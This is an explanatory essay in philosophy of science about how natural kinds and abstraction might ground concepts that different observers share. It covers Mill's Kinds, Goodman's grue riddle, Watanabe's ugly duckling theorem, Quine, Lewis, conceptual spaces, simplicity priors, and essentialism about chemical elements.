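# Natural kinds and abstraction: how the world could ground concepts that different observers share

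## What natural kinds and abstraction are, and what shared concepts would require

A natural kind is a grouping of things that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people who group them. Chemical elements are the usual example. Abstraction replaces a detailed description with a shorter one that keeps what matters for some range of questions, as a weather report replaces the motions of countless air molecules with a temperature and a wind speed. Both ideas bear on the old question of why people in distant societies sometimes sort things alike. The explanation could lie in the world, the people or the contact between them, and it is not obvious which.

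Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) points out that "natural" has many opposites, including "supernatural", "artificial", "social" and "arbitrary", and that philosophers roughly mean the opposite of "arbitrary". "Natural" describes the grouping, so the things in it can be made in a laboratory. Synthetic vitamin C, for example, is the same kind of stuff as the vitamin C in an orange. Many philosophers also allow that money or canoes could form kinds.

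### Why some groupings support predictions and others do not

A chemist who finds that one pure sample of zinc melts at about 420 degrees Celsius can expect the next sample to do the same, and likewise for its density or its reaction with acid. Someone who learns that an object is white can infer very little else about it, since chalk, milk and wedding dresses are all white. Animals born on a Tuesday have a lot in common because they are animals, not because of the day they were born.

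Philosophers call a property or category projectible when its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. In the 1840s, John Stuart Mill based his account of classification on the difference between categories that support such predictions and those that don't. *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds* (Magnus 2015) explains that Mill wrote of "Kinds" with a capital K, never "natural kinds", and meant classes whose members share indefinitely many properties that do not follow from one another. A chemist can recognise phosphorus by a few properties and then rely on its samples sharing countless others, including some that nobody has yet examined. White things share only their whiteness and whatever follows from it. To test whether a doubtful class such as flat-nosed animals is a Kind, Mill proposed asking whether its members share anything besides flat noses, the consequences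 of flat noses, and what all animals share.

William Whewell, whose history of the sciences influenced Mill, thought that every usable classification must be natural to some degree. *Whewell on Natural Classification* (2006) quotes him as writing that "no assertions could be made" about a wholly artificial class. He seems right that we could say nothing informative about such a class, meaning nothing beyond what follows from its definition. Taken literally, though, his claim is too strong, because we can say of animals grouped by their arrival on a Tuesday that none of them arrived on a Wednesday.

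Whewell and Mill differed over why a kind holds together. Whewell thought the inner constitution of a body fixes its properties, so a good classification reveals how things are built. Mill sought no further explanation and treated the fact that certain properties always occur together as a law of nature. Fabian Franklin and Christine Ladd Franklin, replying to one of Mill's critics in 1888, thought this fact did need an explanation. Magnus reports that they offered two possibilities. Either general causal laws connect the properties, as they probably do in sodium, or the members have a common origin, as the members of a biological species do. Philosophers still disagree about whether to look for one underlying property in each kind or to accept a cluster of properties that tend to occur together.

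Supporting predictions, or projectibility, is probably not enough to make a grouping a natural kind. Physicists can rely on negatively charged things to repel one another, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists them, along with white things, as a class whose members share a natural property without forming a kind. Projectibility is better treated as a requirement for natural kinds than as a full definition of them.

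### Realism and conventionalism

Realists about kinds hold that some facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on any mind. Conventionalists hold that the boundaries between kinds come from those who classify things, not from nature. Both views have weaker and stronger versions.

Weak realists claim only that nature contains divisions, so that an attempt at a natural classification can succeed or fail. Some have failed: there was never any such kind as phlogiston, and "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Strong realists add that kinds are themselves entities, so that zinc exists in addition to all the samples of zinc. Khalidi sets this extra claim aside because someone can accept a real relation among all the atoms of beryllium and still see no need for a further thing called beryllium. Weak realism is enough for the question of shared concepts, since observers need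 a division to find, and it matters little here whether the kind is also an entity.

Weak conventionalists doubt that our classifications match whatever divisions nature has. Many readers find this view in John Locke, who thought that any real essences of species would lie in microscopic structure, about which the science of the 1690s could only speculate. Strong conventionalists deny that nature has any divisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the sociologist of science Steve Woolgar, who wrote that "there is no object beyond discourse".

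M. H. Towry, the critic whom the Franklins answered, had made the conventionalist case against Mill in 1887. She argued that nature contains neither the class of white things nor the class of horses: "We made both." She did not deny that horses resemble one another in many respects, but held that it always takes a person to group them into a class. The Franklins granted that every class is an intellectual creation but denied that it is *merely* one. Magnus offers a further reply on Mill's behalf that is hard to answer. If phosphorus were as arbitrary a class as "phosphorus or sandwiches", an experiment on phosphorus would give a chemist no better reason to expect the same result from more phosphorus than from a sandwich. Science therefore needs some distinction between arbitrary and non-arbitrary classes, even if people invent the labels.

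Realists about natural kinds use the no-miracles argument, which says that the categories of mature sciences let people predict, explain and control events, and that this would be an astonishing coincidence if the categories corresponded to nothing. An opponent can accept that some categories work better than others and still deny that they work because they match real kinds. Khalidi, in his entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, observes that the opponent then needs another explanation of why they work. Opponents point to the many kinds that scientists once accepted and later rejected, and to the human interests behind every scheme of classification. Khalidi replies to the second point that one of those interests is finding out what groupings exist, and that pursuing it can lead to real ones.

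The argument from success seriously weakens strong conventionalism, but it gives much less support to any particular list of kinds. A category may work because it roughly overlaps a real division, and several different schemes may work about equally well. Philosophers who accept many schemes as legitimate are called pluralists.

Even if kinds exist independently of minds, different minds might not find the same ones. There could be real divisions that no observer ever notices, which is roughly what Locke feared. Or there could be so many real kinds that two observers each track some of them but have no concept in common. Observers can also share concepts that don't match real kinds. For centuries, physicians widely agreed on sorting patients by the four bodily humours, which have no place in modern medicine.

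Mill had a second notion that brings the two matters closer together. He knew that farmers and botanists classify plants differently, and he wanted a classification that favoured neither. His "natural groups", as distinct from his Kinds, are the classes that would most impress a spectator who knew every property of the things and had no special interest in any. Magnus stresses that the way the world is determines what the Kinds are, while an ideal inquiry determines what the natural groups are. This definition of natural groups nearly guarantees agreement, because two such spectators would have little to disagree about. Actual observers know only a few properties and have many particular aims, and the interesting question is how much they would still agree.

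### Abstraction, from general ideas to shorter descriptions

Locke's theory of abstraction tries to explain where we get concepts such as *horse* or *white*, which cover far more things than anyone has met. In his example, a child begins with ideas of particular people, such as her nurse and her mother. She notices that other things resemble them, leaves out what is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary and Jane, and keeps what they have in common to form the general idea of a human being. The procedure is simpler for *white*. She sees the same colour in chalk, snow and milk, and considers it apart from their other qualities.

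Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, note that readers still disagree about what Locke meant. On one reading the mind keeps the full idea of each particular and attends to only part of it. On the other it builds a new and thinner idea by subtraction. Their main objection applies to both, and it concerns what the process starts from. Suppose a learner is to get the idea *white* from some snowballs:

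- If she already perceives each snowball as cold, round and white, she has the general idea that abstraction was meant to supply.
- If she perceives them only as *this* and *that*, with no features at all, she has no basis for putting them together.
- If she perceives the particular whiteness of each one, she must still notice that these whitenesses are alike, and alike in the right respect. Any two things are alike in endlessly many respects.

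Laurence and Margolis conclude that some general ideas are very probably innate. They offer this as the best explanation, not as a proof, and they still think abstraction produces many of our ideas. Their conclusion matters for agreement between observers because two learners could follow Locke's procedure on the same snowballs and still form different ideas if they started with different ways of registering likeness.

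In its modern sense, abstraction is any replacement of a long description with a shorter one, whether or not it happens in a mind. A good abstraction can still be used to answer the relevant questions. A railway map that leaves out hills and distorts distances works well for someone changing trains but is useless to a hiker. This gives a standard for what to leave out, which Locke's account lacked. But the standard depends on which questions are relevant, so observers with different interests may still choose different abstractions.

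### Measuring what a description keeps

To say how much a shorter description preserves, one needs a measure of information. Claude Shannon supplied the standard one in 1948.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because someone who always bets on heads will seldom be wrong. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

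Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that an observer removes by learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the observer has learned Y. Imagine a town where it rains on half of all days, and a barometer that reads low on nine rainy days in ten and on one dry day in ten. Before looking at it, a resident has 1 bit of uncertainty about rain. Afterwards she has about 0.47 bits, as with the biased coin. The mutual information between barometer and rain is therefore about 0.53 bits. Between the rain and the toss of a fair coin in her kitchen it is zero.

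A variable A screens off B from C when an observer who knows A learns nothing about C by learning B. In symbols, P(C | A, B) = P(C | A). Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. If the first toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), since the coin is now more likely to be the one that favours heads. But an observer who already knows that the coin favours heads puts the chance at 0.9 whatever the first toss was, so the coin's identity screens off the first toss from the second.

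Mill's Kinds play a similar role. A chemist can learn about one lump of phosphorus by testing another because both are phosphorus. If the chemist already knew everything about phosphorus in general, testing the first lump would reveal nothing new about the second. This is only approximately true of real samples, since two lumps from the same jar may also share an impurity.

### Three routes to a shared concept

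Suppose the people of two villages each have a word for the same kind of bird, and both groups exclude the same similar-looking birds. There are at least three possible explanations.

The villagers may share the concept because they live in the same world, where the bird differs from neighbouring species in song, nest, diet and plumage at once, and anyone who paid attention would tell it apart. They may have a similar makeup, with eyes that pick out red and brains that find a red breast striking, whether or not the red goes with any other difference. Or they may have communicated, directly or through traders, so that one village adopted the other's word and its use.

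Since all three routes lead to the same agreement among the villagers, that agreement is evidence against coincidence but does not by itself favour any one route. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* makes a version of this point about agreement across cultures, for instance in recognising fear and anger. Such agreement may mean that investigators are finding objective categories, or that human minds make certain groupings stand out.

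Communication spreads bad categories as well as good ones. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose examples the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, traced the modern category of child abuse to discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961, from which it passed into law, social work, policing and schools. "Satanic ritual abuse" also became a widely shared idea, and it led to an exhaustive investigation in Britain in the 1990s. Investigators found real cases of child abuse, but an independent commission found no evidence for the satanic charges. The search for cases distinguished the two categories, which a count of how many people used each term would not have done.

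The routes can also overlap. If natural selection shaped our sense of which things are alike, as the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested, then our similar makeup partly reflects the world our ancestors lived in. A concept that millions of people learned from others may have begun with one person who observed the world carefully.

Researchers have to vary the routes separately to tell them apart. If contact explains an agreement, the agreement should be weaker among groups that never met. If makeup explains it, observers with other senses or other ways of learning should sort things differently, even when they study the same objects. Agreement between observers who differ in makeup and have had no contact is much better evidence that the world explains the agreement. Such observers are hard to find among humans, who all have much the same eyes and brains.

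## Why shared evidence does not by itself produce shared concepts

Two observers who have never met could examine exactly the same things, record them without mistakes, and still sort them differently and disagree about what to expect from the next one. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument for this in the 1950s, using the example of emeralds. If he was right, observers who agree must have something in common besides their evidence, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what it is.

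### Green and grue

Generalisations, like categories, can be projectible or not. "All copper conducts electricity" is projectible and "all the men in this room are third sons" is not, though both have the same logical form. Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, concluded that we cannot tell from a generalisation's form alone whether its instances support it.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how serious the problem is. Choose a future moment *t*, such as the start of 2050. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. A grue thing doesn't have to change colour. A grue emerald that a miner first digs up in 2060, for example, has been blue all along.

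Every emerald examined so far has been green. Since all those examinations took place before 2050, every one of those emeralds has also been grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but on the green hypothesis the emerald of 2060 will be green, and on the grue hypothesis it will be blue. The same point holds for probabilities. If E is the record so far, then

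P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

The ratio stays the same because E is certain on either hypothesis. Someone who finds the green hypothesis far more believable after seeing a thousand emeralds must have found it more believable before seeing any. The color of the first new emerald found in 2050 will show which of these two hypotheses is wrong, but anyone can then define another word like "grue" with a later date.

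Goodman thought it obvious that only the green hypothesis gains support, and complained that no theory of evidence explained why. Similar definitions can make the evidence appear to support almost any prediction. For example, he used "emerose" for emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later. All the emeroses examined so far are grue, which by the same reasoning supports the prediction that roses examined after *t* will be blue.

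A natural objection is that "grue" is disjunctive: it joins two unrelated properties with "or" and throws in a date. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* describe a similar thought, that grue is unnatural because its definition depends on "green" and "blue". Goodman himself discussed the complaint about the date, and his reply works against the other versions too. He added the word "bleen", which swaps the two colours:

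| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before *t* | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before *t* | bleen | grue |

Explaining "grue" to someone who grew up with "green" and "blue" takes an "or" and a date, but so does explaining "green" to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen". For her, "green" means "grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*". So if we can reject "grue" because it is disjunctive in our language, she can reject "green" for the same reason in hers.

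Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* defines disjunction in terms of entailment, without relying on any particular language. A property is the disjunction of two others if each of them entails it and it entails everything that they both entail. But by this definition green is also a disjunction, of being green and examined before *t* with being green and not examined before *t*. Only the most specific properties are not disjunctions, so the definition gives no reason to prefer green.

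Background knowledge doesn't settle the matter either. We know that pieces of iron are alike in conductivity, and so are pieces of rubber, which seems to be why we can infer from one piece of copper how the rest conduct. That inference relies on the broader rule that things of the same material conduct alike. Goodman pointed out that iron and rubber are also instances of the stranger rule that things conduct alike if they are all of the same material or all on the same desk. We would have to explain why these instances support only the ordinary rule, which is the original problem again.

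Goodman proposed that "green" is projectible because it is more entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this solution fails. Even if it succeeded, it would explain agreement only among people with a common history of prediction. In a community that had always predicted with "grue", that word would be the entrenched one, and people there would be as justified in using it as we are in using "green".

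### The ugly duckling theorem

The grue speaker may seem to be ignoring the plain fact that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one. But the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that the usual explanation of likeness, that things are alike when they share many properties, fails if every property counts equally. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

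Suppose there are three objects, swans A and B and duckling C, and every possible class of them counts as a property. Every pair then shares exactly two properties. Each object is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The two swans share {A, B} and {A, B, C}, swan A and the duckling share {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and swan B and the duckling share {B, C} and {A, B, C}.

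With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ possible classes. Any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects may be in or out. Another 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain only the first of the pair, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain only the second. If each class counts as a property, and likeness is the proportion of the properties held by at least one of two things that both hold, then every pair is alike to the same degree, one third.

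Most of these classes look silly, but if we count only features that seem sensible, such as size and colour, which birds are alike depends on the features we choose. Suppose that swan A is large and white, swan B is small and white, and the duckling is small and dark. By size and colour, the duckling has something in common with swan B and nothing with swan A. Now suppose we say that a bird "matches" if it is large and white or small and dark, and we describe the birds by colour and matching instead. The duckling and swan A both match and swan B does not, so the duckling now has something in common with swan A and nothing with swan B.

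Size looks as contrived as "matching" when it is defined in terms of color and matching. A bird is then large if it is white and matches, or if it is dark and does not match. Grue has the same structure, with green and blue in place of white and dark, and the date of examination in place of size. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe 1986) treats the emerald and the duckling as cases of one general theorem.

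Some writers have come close to accepting that overall likeness is an illusion. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who wrote in a book on biodiversity that if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally similar. Blumson finds this absurd and concludes that some properties must carry more weight than others. He also denies that the problem comes from having infinitely many properties, since it already arises with three birds. Goodman thought the weights reflect what matters to us, while the philosopher David Lewis thought they reflect how natural the properties are. If Lewis was right, strangers would have much more reason to agree on which things are alike.

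### Rival theories of the same observations

Later observations will distinguish the green hypothesis from the grue one. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered theories that no observation could ever distinguish. His thesis was roughly that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it but implies all the same observations. He left open whether the thesis is true.

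Theories that differ only in wording do not count as rivals. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book would contradict the old one sentence by sentence, but we would call it the same theory in odd language. The mathematician Henri Poincaré offered a better candidate for a pair of rival theories that fit the same evidence. One physicist believes that space is infinite and that objects keep their size as they move, while another believes that space is a finite ball in which everything, including rulers, shrinks towards the edge in just the right proportion. No measurement they make could distinguish the two accounts. But even these accounts can be translated into each other by reinterpreting the word "distance", so it is hard to find an example that clearly supports the thesis in its strongest form.

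Theories that match on every observation can still differ in their posits, the unobserved things and quantities they use to explain what people observe. Two scientists could therefore agree about every instrument reading and still have different concepts of what produces the readings. Albert Einstein accepted that no logical path leads from observations to a theory, but thought that in practice the phenomena single out one theoretical system. The history of physics partly supports him, since serious rivals that match on every observation are rare. But those physicists also share training and a taste for certain kinds of theory, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a very different observer would posit.

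### Similarity standards that evolve

Quine (1969) answered Goodman in *Natural Kinds*, where he wrote that nothing is more basic to thought and language than our sense of similarity. Even to learn a word, the learner has to notice both that the present situation resembles earlier ones in which people used the word and that the present sound resembles the earlier sounds. For Quine, green emeralds support a prediction about the next emerald because two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even when the green one and the blue one are both grue.

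Quine thought that humans, like other animals, are born with a standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard it could never form a habit, because all stimuli would be equally alike, much as in Watanabe's theorem. Quine thought the standard works so well because natural selection favours animals whose expectations come true.

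But natural selection has acted only on past cases. As long as *t* lies in the future, an ancestor who looked for grue leaves would have picked the same leaves as one who looked for green leaves, and would have left just as many children. A defender of Quine can answer that sorting by green takes only eyes, while sorting by grue also takes a record of when each thing was first examined, and this extra machinery brings no gain. That seems a good explanation of why animals like us see green and not grue, but it relies on our own physics to determine what counts as extra machinery, and a determined grue speaker would want to rewrite that physics too.

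Observers with other senses and needs would have evolved other innate standards of similarity, which is the bigger difficulty for agreement. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), however, Quine describes a person's sense of similarity as changing and even becoming "multiple" with maturity, and eventually giving way to standards from scientific theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of zoology, where biologists can replace the question of how similar two animals are with the question of how recently their last common ancestor lived. Two observers who began with quite different impressions of whales and fish could both reach that standard.

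This is probably the most hopeful part of Quine's view for anyone who expects differently built observers to converge, but it depends on their sciences correcting them in the same direction, and his 1975 thesis casts doubt on that. He was also cautious about what convergence would achieve. Hubálek (2025) quotes him as saying that relative similarity is objective but natural kinds are not. Observers could agree on every comparison of similarity, such as that a wolf is more like a dog than like a cat, and still draw the boundary of "dog" in different places.

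Philosophers who explain likeness by shared properties face a further problem that Quine avoids. Olson argues in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts* that they have no satisfying answer to someone who makes inferences with "grue". Grue things share the property of being grue, so that person can also appeal to a shared property to say they are alike.

### Natural properties

Another reply is that being grue is not a real property, or at least not one that makes things alike. Philosophers call a conception of properties abundant if it allows a property for every possible description, and sparse if it allows only a select few. On a sparse conception, it seems that the duckling and the swan should be less alike than the two swans.

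Blumson shows that restricting which properties exist is harder than it sounds. The philosopher David Armstrong excluded negative and disjunctive properties but accepted conjunctive ones, provided that something has them. A thing that is red and square therefore also has the conjunctive property of being red and square. But being red is logically equivalent to being either red or red-and-square. Redness is then a disjunction of two properties, and so excluded, unless redness and being red-and-square are the same property. The same reasoning applies to squareness. On this view each thing has exactly one property, and things that differ at all share no properties. John Bacon published this argument in 1986, and Blumson takes it to reveal a deep fault in Armstrong's conception rather than a slip in its wording.

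Lewis kept all the properties and ranked them. The most natural were those on the short list of fundamental physics, such as charge and mass, and others were less natural the longer the definition it took to build them from that list. He also gave naturalness a role in fixing what words mean. People's use of a word never settles its meaning completely. Everything we have ever called "green" was also grue, so our past use fits both. Lewis held that the right interpretation is the one that best balances fit with people's use against the naturalness of the properties, and so "green" means green. (Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had a different account, on which a kind word refers to whatever has the same inner nature as certain samples.)

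If Lewis was right, two communities could mean the same thing without having similar eyes or brains, because the ranking of properties by naturalness would be the same for both. That is a large assumption, and it secures less agreement than it first appears to. If, after 2050, one community applied the word it had used for green emeralds to blue ones, as it had always expected to, its use would fit "grue" much better than "green", and naturalness might not outweigh that. Lewis's theory helps explain how people disposed to use a word in the same way can mean the same thing by it, but not why strangers would have the same dispositions.

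Lewis's critics also doubt that fundamental physics is the right place to look. Blumson cites Jonathan Schaffer's objection that ordinary objects do not typically resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. Two swans are alike in shape, plumage and behaviour, but a definition of "swan" in terms of charge and mass would be enormously long, and nobody has shown that it would be shorter than the definitions of all the strange rivals. Putnam worried more generally that a theory of how words refer is only more words in need of interpretation. Lewis replied that the constraint holds because of how the world is, whether or not anyone states it.

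### Convex regions in a similarity space

Blumson quotes the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors as seeing "no way of defining similarity as the number of shared properties". In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Gärdenfors instead started from similarity and treated it as distance. Colours, for example, have positions along the dimensions of hue, brightness and saturation, and two colours are more similar the closer together they are. On this account, a natural property is a convex region of such a space, which means that the region includes everything between any two of its points, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is also red.

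This fits many intuitions. Blumson observes that "red or orange" should count for more in judgements of likeness than "yellow or purple", and in a space of hues red and orange form one connected stretch while yellow and purple do not. Grue fails the test. If we place each stone by its colour and the date on which someone first examines it, a turquoise stone from 2050 lies halfway between two grue stones, a green one from 2030 and a blue one from 2070. The turquoise stone is not grue, because it is neither green nor blue.

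Whether a concept forms a convex region depends on the choice of axes. A grue speaker could draw a space with an axis from grue to bleen, in which grue is a convex region and green is split in two. Gärdenfors, like Quine, used evolution to explain why we have the dimensions we do, so his account has the same problems as Quine's. Blumson adds the logical objection that if convex regions serve as a sparse list of properties to count, they run into much the same trouble as Armstrong's list. Gärdenfors can avoid this by measuring distances instead of counting properties.

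Two observers don't need identical spaces to agree on which regions are convex. A convex region stays convex when the axes are uniformly stretched or rotated, and along a single dimension it stays convex under any change of scale that keeps the order. One creature might hear a difference in pitch as twice as large as another does, and they would still agree about which sounds lie between two others. In two or more dimensions, uneven bending can make a convex region non-convex. So Gärdenfors's account requires observers to share the rough geometry of their senses, which is less than Quine's account requires but still a good deal. Even if their spaces were identical, convexity would not determine where they draw the lines between concepts, because they could cut a range of hues into three stretches or seven, at any points, and every piece would be convex.

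### Short descriptions

Scientists generally prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, and a natural way to measure a theory's simplicity is by the length of its shortest description. In English, "all emeralds are green" is much shorter than the grue hypothesis, which needs an "or" and a date. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability before any evidence comes in. If the grue hypothesis takes 20 more bits to state, it starts out about a million times less probable (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Emeralds observed before 2050 fit both hypotheses equally well, so they don't change this ratio, and the green hypothesis remains about a million times more probable until then.

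Preferring short descriptions gives a precise reason to choose "green" over "grue", and it needs no assumptions about eyes or evolution. But the length of a description depends on the language used, and for someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are green" takes more bits to express. Two observers who both prefer short descriptions will agree about emeralds only if their basic vocabularies are similar, or if enough evidence separates the hypotheses to overcome the difference in vocabulary.

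One response is to argue that some vocabularies are better starting points than others. The LessWrong post *The New Riddle of Induction: Neutral and Relative Perspectives on Color* proposes that a neutral perspective on colour exists, and that a reasoner who can never be certain of occupying it may still give that possibility a significantly higher probability. The proposal would lead strangers to the same concepts if they could all recognise the neutral perspective. But a grue speaker will feel just as sure that her own perspective is neutral, so strangers need a way to recognise neutrality that does not depend on how natural a vocabulary seems to its user.

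## Kinds united by one underlying property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines essentialism as the view that each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Essentialists think that two people who studied the same substance for long enough could both find its essence, even if they first noticed different things about it, and so avoid disputes about words. The chemical elements fit this account best, though even they raise some difficulties for it.

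### What the charge of a nucleus fixes

The nucleus of every silver atom contains 47 protons, each with one unit of positive charge. A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons, so neutral silver has 47 electrons. The nucleus attracts the electrons, and they repel one another. The exclusion principle of quantum mechanics keeps them from all occupying the lowest-energy state, so they fill a series of shells. The charge of the nucleus therefore determines how the electrons are arranged in an undisturbed atom, and the outermost electrons largely determine how the atom bonds with others.

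One additional proton can greatly change how an element reacts. Argon has 18 protons and therefore 18 electrons, which give it a complete outer set of eight. Removing one electron takes about 15.8 electronvolts, and argon hardly ever reacts with anything. Potassium has 19 of each, and its last electron is alone in the next shell. Removing that electron takes only 4.3 electronvolts, and potassium reacts so readily that it catches fire in water.

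In *Putting Modal Metaphysics First*, Antonella Mallozzi argues that having atomic number 47, meaning 47 protons in each atom, is the essence of silver because it causes the other properties that samples of silver share. These include silver's melting point, softness, conductivity and resistance to corrosion. Its white shine depends partly on the number of protons, but also on the light and the observer's eyes. Mallozzi thinks silver might have been blue and dull in other conditions. Creatures that saw only ultraviolet light of about 320 nanometres would find silver dull, because it reflects little light at that wavelength, but they could still discover that its atoms have 47 protons.

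The boundaries between elements also do not depend on the observer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no atom lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18, because a nucleus cannot contain a fraction of a proton. Two observers therefore cannot place this boundary at different points, as they can when dividing a range of hues. The elements have the kind of gaps that Locke expected between genuine species, though he thought observation showed only smooth gradations.

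### From atomic weight to atomic number

Chemists had a good classification of the elements before anyone knew about protons. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged them mainly by atomic weight and found that similar elements recurred at intervals. Ordering them strictly by weight put a few pairs in the wrong order. Tellurium is heavier than iodine (127.6 against 126.9), but iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine, so Mendeleev put it after tellurium and wrongly assumed that the measured weight of tellurium was inaccurate. Chemists met the same problem with argon and potassium after the discovery of argon in 1894.

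The English physicist Henry Moseley found a better ordering in 1913. He fired electrons at samples of different elements and measured the frequency ν of the X-rays that came off. For the strongest X-ray line, the frequency follows the rule

√ν ∝ Z − 1,

where Z is the atomic number, so the square root of the frequency rises by the same amount from each element to the next. Cobalt and nickel came out in the order that their chemistry suggested, which is the reverse of their order by weight. Moseley's sequence also had gaps at 43, 61 and 75, and later researchers found elements to fill all three.

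The weights had misled chemists because nuclei also contain neutrons, which add weight but no charge. Atoms of one element can have different numbers of neutrons, and the chemist Frederick Soddy named these varieties isotopes, also in 1913. Tellurium is heavier than iodine because its common isotopes contain so many neutrons. In 1923 an international committee of chemists adopted atomic number as the criterion for an element.

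This is good evidence that the order of the elements is a feature of the world. Moseley's X-rays come from electrons deep inside the atom, while chemical reactions involve the outer ones, so the two methods could easily have disagreed. Moseley already knew the periodic table, but his knowledge could not have made the frequencies rise in equal steps. Still, atomic weight is a real quantity too, and it served chemists well for over forty years. If they had stopped investigating in 1900, they would all have agreed on a criterion that was slightly wrong.

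### Reference through samples

Jewellers recognised silver for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. In the 1970s, the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a kind word like "silver" doesn't mean whatever description a speaker has in mind. If it did, an ancient jeweller and a modern chemist would be talking about different things.

Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, explains their case with tigers. Suppose that "tiger" means a four-legged, meat-eating, cat-like animal with a tawny coat and black stripes. A robot could look and behave just like that, so fitting the description is not enough to be a tiger. A tiger also need not fit the description, since we might all have been hallucinating the stripes.

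Kripke and Putnam proposed that a word for a natural kind gets its reference from samples. Someone points to the liquid in a lake and calls it "water", meaning that liquid and anything else of the same kind. Another liquid is of the same kind if it shares the sample's inner nature, which the speaker need not know. Other people learn the word from the speaker and use it for the same stuff.

Putnam illustrated this with Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the liquid's chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam held that they were nevertheless talking about different substances, because their samples were different. In experiments,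 however, ordinary speakers tended to agree that a liquid of this sort is water in one sense but not in another.

The same theory explains how people with very different beliefs can talk about one substance. Aristotle thought that water was an element, and a modern chemist thinks it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. On Putnam's account they disagree about the same stuff, because both learned their words from people who had pointed to samples of it. Koslicki argues that the arguments show only that kind words are not shorthand for descriptions. She does not think they establish Kripke's further claim that such words are "rigid", meaning that they refer to the same thing in every possible situation. But the weaker conclusion is enough for people to talk about the same stuff in the actual world.

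However, people can refer to the same kind without having the same concept of it. Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" referred to elms because experts could tell the difference. Two people might both refer to elms in this way without sharing any predictions about them. Samples give them a shared subject about which they can correct each other.

Samples also leave open which kind a word refers to. Someone who points to a gold ring is pointing to gold, but also to a metal, a piece of jewellery and probably some copper, since jewellers usually mix the two. Telling a listener to apply the word to "the same kind of thing" doesn't help until speaker and listener agree on which similarity matters. The speaker could add that she means the substance that makes the ring heavy and yellow, but then the word's reference depends partly on a description. Lewis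 would answer that more natural properties are better candidates for reference, but being a metal seems fairly natural too.

Many readers took the theory to show that kinds have essences. Mumford (2005), in *Kinds, essences, powers*, accepts Nathan Salmon's argument that we cannot validly infer essence from reference. According to the theory, "water" refers to whatever shares the samples' inner nature. To conclude that water must be H₂O, we also need the premise that two liquids are the same substance only if they have the same chemical composition, and that premise does not follow from a theory of words. Putnam later turned against essences. O'Dwyer (2025), in *Explanatory Challenges and Neo-Aristotelian Essentialism*, reports that by 1981 Putnam was calling philosophers who appealed to essences "relics", because he thought finding an essence would require a god's-eye view of the world.

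### Super-explanatory properties

More recent essentialists have tried to support the missing premise with science. In *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020) argue that kinds typically have core properties that explain the many others their members share. They call these core properties super-explanatory and take them to be the kinds' essences. They grant that kinds are complicated, but think that philosophers of science have overlooked this unity because of the complications.

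Like the Franklins in 1888, Mallozzi thinks we need to explain why so many properties keep occurring together in a kind such as silver, and she infers that they have a common cause. This cause works together with the laws of nature and the surroundings, which is why silver, whose atoms always have 47 protons, is solid at room temperature and liquid in a furnace. On her view, scientists discover essences without needing any special insight.

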